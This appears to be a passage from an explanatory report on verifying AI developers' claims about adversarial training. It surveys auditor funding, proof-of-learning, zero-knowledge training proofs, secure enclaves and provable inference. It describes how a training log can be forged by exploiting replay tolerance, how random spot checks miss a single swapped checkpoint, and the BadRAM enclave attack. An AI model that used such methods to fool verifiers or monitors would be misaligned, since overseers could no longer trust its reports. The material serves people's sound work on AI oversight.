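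An AI auditor would repeat EY's mistake if it accepted the company's own list of training runs without comparing it with cloud bills or chip logs. Catching that kind of mistake takes an auditor who insists on evidence from another source and an overseer who checks that the auditor got it. Rules about fees or friendships would not have caught it.

Accreditation would give customers some assurance that an auditor is competent and has declared its conflicts of interest. But there are no agreed criteria for what counts as adversarial training, so an accreditor that started now might only test whether audit firms keep good records, and might exclude small research groups that understand the models better. Accrediting auditors for particular tasks, such as tracing released weights to a training run, would be more useful as the methods for each task become established.

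Changing who pays auditors would address the problem of fees more directly. The six signatories could pay into a fund, and a public body could choose their auditors and pay them from it. The companies could then not withhold fees or future work from an auditor who published an unwelcome report. US national banks already cover most of their federal supervisor's costs through compulsory fees. But the public body would need enough technical knowledge to choose auditors well, and protection from politicians who wanted a favourable report on a national champion.

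## Proving by cryptography and hardware how a model was trained

The public usually has to accept an auditor's conclusion without seeing most of the evidence. Technical attestation could reduce this reliance on auditors. It is cryptographic or hardware evidence that a particular program ran on particular data or weights, and it can let a company prove claims about its training without revealing the data. The two highest assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depend on attestation tools. These have improved quickly since 2024, but apparently nobody has used them on the complete training of a leading commercial model.

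### The building blocks

An auditor can use a hash, a short code computed from a file, to match a company's released weights to a training run. In practice, nobody can construct a second file with the same hash.

A company can commit to its training data without revealing it by publishing a hash of the data. If it later shows the data to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed anything. For a large data set, the company can hash each item, then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With this arrangement, called a Merkle tree, the company can prove that an attack belongs to a committed set of a million by revealing that attack and about 20 hashes.

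A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a record, but not that the record is true.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program while preventing the machine's owner from reading or altering it. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. A remote user who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature to find out which program is running.

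A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers in it. Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the work. Suppose a company says that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers, r, and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

If each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications of individual numbers, while the test takes three million. If C is wrong and each number in r has a billion possible values, the test has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the error. Zero-knowledge systems apply related random tests to numbers that the company has committed to, so the verifier never sees the matrices.

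### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can check a training run by repeating it, but that doubles the computation. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that requires less. The trainer logs checkpoints, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next few steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint, concentrating on the steps that changed the weights most. The researchers tested the method on small image-recognition networks.

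The comparison has to allow for small differences, because repeating a training step rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Such a log therefore shows only that each checkpoint is a plausible result of the step before it, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out.

Attackers can exploit that tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes how to fake a log with less computation than real training takes. The attacker starts with a finished model, invents a series of checkpoints leading up to it, and slightly alters the data until each training step ends close enough to the next invented checkpoint. A company could use such a log as false evidence that it did adversarial training.

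*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that makes such fakes harder to produce. The trainer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the data. This prevents the trainer from trying thousands of seeds until one suits a fake log.

The researchers also used the fact that models temporarily do better on examples they have just seen. Suppose a company says it trained on 500 attacks just before checkpoint 40. At that checkpoint, the model's average error might be 1.8 on those attacks and 2.1 on similar attacks used later in the run. If the two errors were equal, the company probably hadn't trained on the 500 attacks when it said it had.

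These methods caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known in 2023. But *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the test based on recent examples is poor at detecting extra data, because a company can train on everything it lists and on other data too. This is a serious problem for checking the claim "we trained on nothing that would weaken the effect", though only a small one for checking "we trained on these attacks".

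An auditor with enough computing power can repeat the whole training run. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the auditor retrains the model and hashes the weights along the way. If the auditor's hashes differ from the developer's, the two sides search for the first step on which they disagree, halving the range each time. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, but the auditor must first complete a second training run.

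Liu and Sharma's own system moves most of this work to the trainer. At each training step, it records short fingerprints of the weights, the data and the optimizer (the part of the training program that decides how to change the weights). It chains these records with hashes and signs them. It also repeats about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, on the trainer's machines. The verifier can then check the signed record without any graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI training.

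The largest model in their tests had 2.02 billion parameters (weights), more than any model tested with the other replay methods described here. Training took at most 19% longer than usual and used at most 11% more memory. Repeating 1% of the steps would miss all of ten false steps about 90% of the time, and all of 300 false steps about 5% of the time. The researchers found that this almost always caught amounts of bad data large enough to poison a model.

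The weak point is the program that signs the records, because it runs on the trainer's own computer. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't copy or change it. Cryptographers have broken earlier programs that relied on disguised code, so the method may not stop a company with skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat. It would be much better at catching an academic who had secretly trained on the test questions, which is close to Liu and Sharma's main purpose.

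### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With zero-knowledge proofs, a company doesn't have to show anyone its checkpoints, and the verifier doesn't have to trust a program on the company's computer. However, the proofs require a lot of extra computing.

In 2023 researchers could prove the training of a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, could prove full training steps for an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen took 882 seconds to prove each step, but that checking a proof took 0.13 seconds. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take about ten days.

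Later researchers proved training on much larger models by using a method that takes less computation. This method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved LoRA steps on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Their proofs cover the model's predictions, the calculation of how each added weight should change, and the change itself.

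*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts this system's proving time at two to four minutes per step on one GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. One reason is that AI chips are fast at rough arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one LoRA step on a seven-billion-parameter model, these results take up about 2.9 terabytes, so the system has to process the model one layer at a time.

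*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to what is needed to verify a claim about adversarial training. It describes a proof that a company started from known weights, applied an agreed training program to a committed data set, and picked examples in the agreed way. The system combines the proofs for individual steps into one certificate. Xia and colleagues list it as taking 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but they found no reported model size, so its speed is hard to compare with zkLoRA's.

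The current record for zero-knowledge proofs of language-model training appears to be 13 billion parameters, and only for LoRA. Published proofs of training that changes all the weights cover models with only tens of millions of parameters. A company that adversarially trained a large model by changing all its weights couldn't yet prove it this way.

Some researchers prove facts about the finished model instead of its training. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This makes sense for simple models, but nobody knows what the best possible language model would be. Liang and colleagues prove a model's score on a test that the auditor chooses after the company has committed to the weights. They estimate that this would take 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter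 model, based on measurements of separate operations. As with other tests of behaviour, a good score wouldn't show how the company trained the model.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a system for models with 100 billion to a trillion parameters. The company would commit to its program, data and starting weights, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network would independently record what the company's computers sent each other. An auditor would pick random steps, and the company would prove that those steps matched both sets of records.

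Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built it yet. The design covers only pretraining and leaves reinforcement learning for later, though Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all describe adversarial training that uses it. Reinforcement learning is harder to prove because the model produces its own attempts during training, so a proof also has to cover how the model produced them and how the company scored them.

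### Enclaves, and what people already use

Enclaves are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs and are already in commercial use. Since 2024 Apple has used hardware attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records hashes of the server software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Before sending a request, the phone checks the server's signed report of its software and encrypts the request so that only servers running software in the log can read it. Outside researchers can download the software and look for flaws.

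Users still have to trust Apple, which makes both the chips and the software. But Apple would find it hard to secretly run different server software for one customer, because phones would not use software that wasn't in the log. The system provides evidence about what runs on the servers, but not about how Apple trained its models.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to safety tests. The model and the test questions go into an enclave, which runs an agreed program and signs the result. The paper's prototype ran common benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. A user could later check that a service runs the model that passed. The design still requires trusting the companies that make the hardware.

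That dependence is a practical risk. In December 2024 researchers disclosed BadRAM, an attack that used about $10 of equipment to defeat AMD's enclave technology by tampering with a memory module. AMD issued a fix. The attack required physical access to the machine, which an AI company has if the enclave is in its own data centre.

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used non-sensitive substitutes for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology data set. A researcher wrote the test using invented data, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. An enclave on Microsoft's cloud,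 which combined an Nvidia H100 GPU with AMD's technology, then ran the code and returned the result.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call. Agreement would probably take much longer if the secrets were real. The researchers also hadn't yet found a way to hide the model's design from whoever wrote the test.

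OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later pilot in which AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, inside enclaves. Neither tester saw the weights. Google DeepMind didn't see the testers' questions or the model's answers, so Google couldn't have trained the model on the questions or given them special treatment. The pilot tested the model's behaviour, but the same arrangement could let an auditor examine training records that a company won't hand over.

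The table compares the newer designs.

| Design | What it can establish | What the verifier must trust | Reported cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | Training followed the declared program and data | The disguised signing program | Up to 19% more time | 2.02 billion parameters |
| Kaizen | Each full training step was correct | Cryptography | 882 seconds per step | 10.1 million parameters |
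| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | Each LoRA step was correct | Cryptography | 122–249 seconds per step | 13 billion parameters |
| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | The finished model's score on the auditor's test | Cryptography | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters, separate operations only |
| Enclave pilots (OpenMined) | An agreed test ran on the model | Chip makers and the service that checks their signatures | Under 5% slowdown from the GPU enclave | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |

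### A design for one claim

Suppose the company behind M2, the imaginary model from the audit example, trained it for 20,000 steps on a data mixture that included attacks, and now says, "The model we serve had adversarial training." The company and a verifier could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, the company commits to the code, the settings, the starting weights, the ordinary data and the attacks. It publishes one signed hash covering all of them.
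2. During training, it saves a checkpoint every 20 steps, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. It publishes a hash for each checkpoint that also depends on the previous hash, so it can't change one checkpoint later without changing every hash after it.
3. After the run, the verifier picks 100 segments at random. If the company had known the choice earlier, it could have followed the program only in those segments.
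4. For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, repeats the 20 steps with the committed code and data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier also confirms that the data includes the attacks.
5. The company shows that the model answering users has the weights from the last checkpoint.

Suppose the company left the attacks out of ten segments to save time. The verifier misses this only if all 100 chosen segments come from the 990 honest ones, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is

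$$1-\frac{\binom{990}{100}}{\binom{1000}{100}}\approx 0.65.$$

Each false segment has a 90% chance of going undetected, and 0.9<sup>10</sup> is about 0.35, which is nearly the same answer. To raise the chance of detection to 95%, the verifier would have to check 258 segments.

Random checks are much worse at catching a single large lie. The company could train honestly for 999 segments and swap in a different model's weights in the remaining one. Checking 100 segments would catch this only 10% of the time. The verifier should also measure how far the weights moved in every segment and repeat the ones with the largest changes, as Jia and colleagues did.

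Repeating 100 segments takes about 10% of the original run's computing. The verifier could repeat them inside an enclave to keep the weights secret. If the company had used LoRA on a 13-billion-parameter model, it could supply zero-knowledge proofs instead. At 249 seconds per step, proving the 2,000 chosen steps would take about six days on one GPU, compared with 58 days to prove the whole run.

The last step, linking the trained weights to the model that answers users, has become much more practical. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and prove that a response came from it. It works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the largest model in the training proofs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype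 for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. A company could manage that overhead if it had to prove only a few answers. Proving one in 10,000 would add about 1% to its computation. Someone else would have to pick the answers after the company had sent them.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a rival system and describes FlashProve's limits. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, and it doesn't check the random choices that a model makes when writing. Using Sable to prove a whole reply from a 32-billion-parameter model, including those choices, takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the reply. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs could reveal a secret model completely, so Sable is better suited to models whose weights are already public.

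Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, and the company has to serve that version for the proofs to apply. In Solberg's test on a 32-billion-parameter model, the exact version's top-ranked next token differed from the original's about 14% of the time. The verifier therefore also has to check the conversion, and ideally test whether the converted model resists attacks as well as the original.

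### What the proofs leave out

A perfect proof would show that the company ran the committed program on the committed data, but not that the program is really "adversarial training". An auditor still has to read the code and try a sample of the attacks on the older model, M1, as in the audit example. Cryptography guarantees that the auditor sees the same attacks that the company used.

Later training can also undo the effect. If the company secretly trains M2 after the last checkpoint, the served weights will no longer match it. But if the company openly adds a final round to make M2 more polite, it can commit to that round too and pass every check, even if M2 now obeys attacks it used to ignore. The verifier then needs a new test of the finished model. Liang and colleagues' protocol would suit this in principle, because the company has to commit to the weights before seeing the test. However,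 their proposed safety scores mostly measure the probability the model assigns to a given reply, such as a refusal. An auditor who wants to know how M2 behaves over an hour of browsing would learn more by running it in an enclave.

Re-running the same training can give different results, because computers round numbers as they add them and GPUs may add them in a different order each time. On a machine that keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A verifier that accepts only exact matches may therefore fail an honest company, but allowing large differences gives a dishonest company room to fake a log.

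Companies can force their GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the overhead at 1.6–8.2% for a seven-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. For one common way of splitting a model across GPUs, however, the available settings for fixing the order reduce communication speed by 64–89%. Most companies would probably refuse that slowdown just to make an audit easier, so an auditor may have to accept approximate matches and investigate any large difference.

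None of this reveals a model that the company never declared, such as the bank's custom version in the audit example, or a training run on computers that the verifier doesn't know about. Some researchers want to detect hidden runs by monitoring data centres. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would record traffic between computers and re-run random samples of their work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking for a property called compartmentalization. Work such as answering users has this property naturally, but large training runs can't have it.

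Like compute accounting, these methods are better suited to exposing a secret attempt to train a new leading model than to exposing a short round of extra training. Finding a short round still falls mostly to human auditors, who check the company's bills and interview its engineers.
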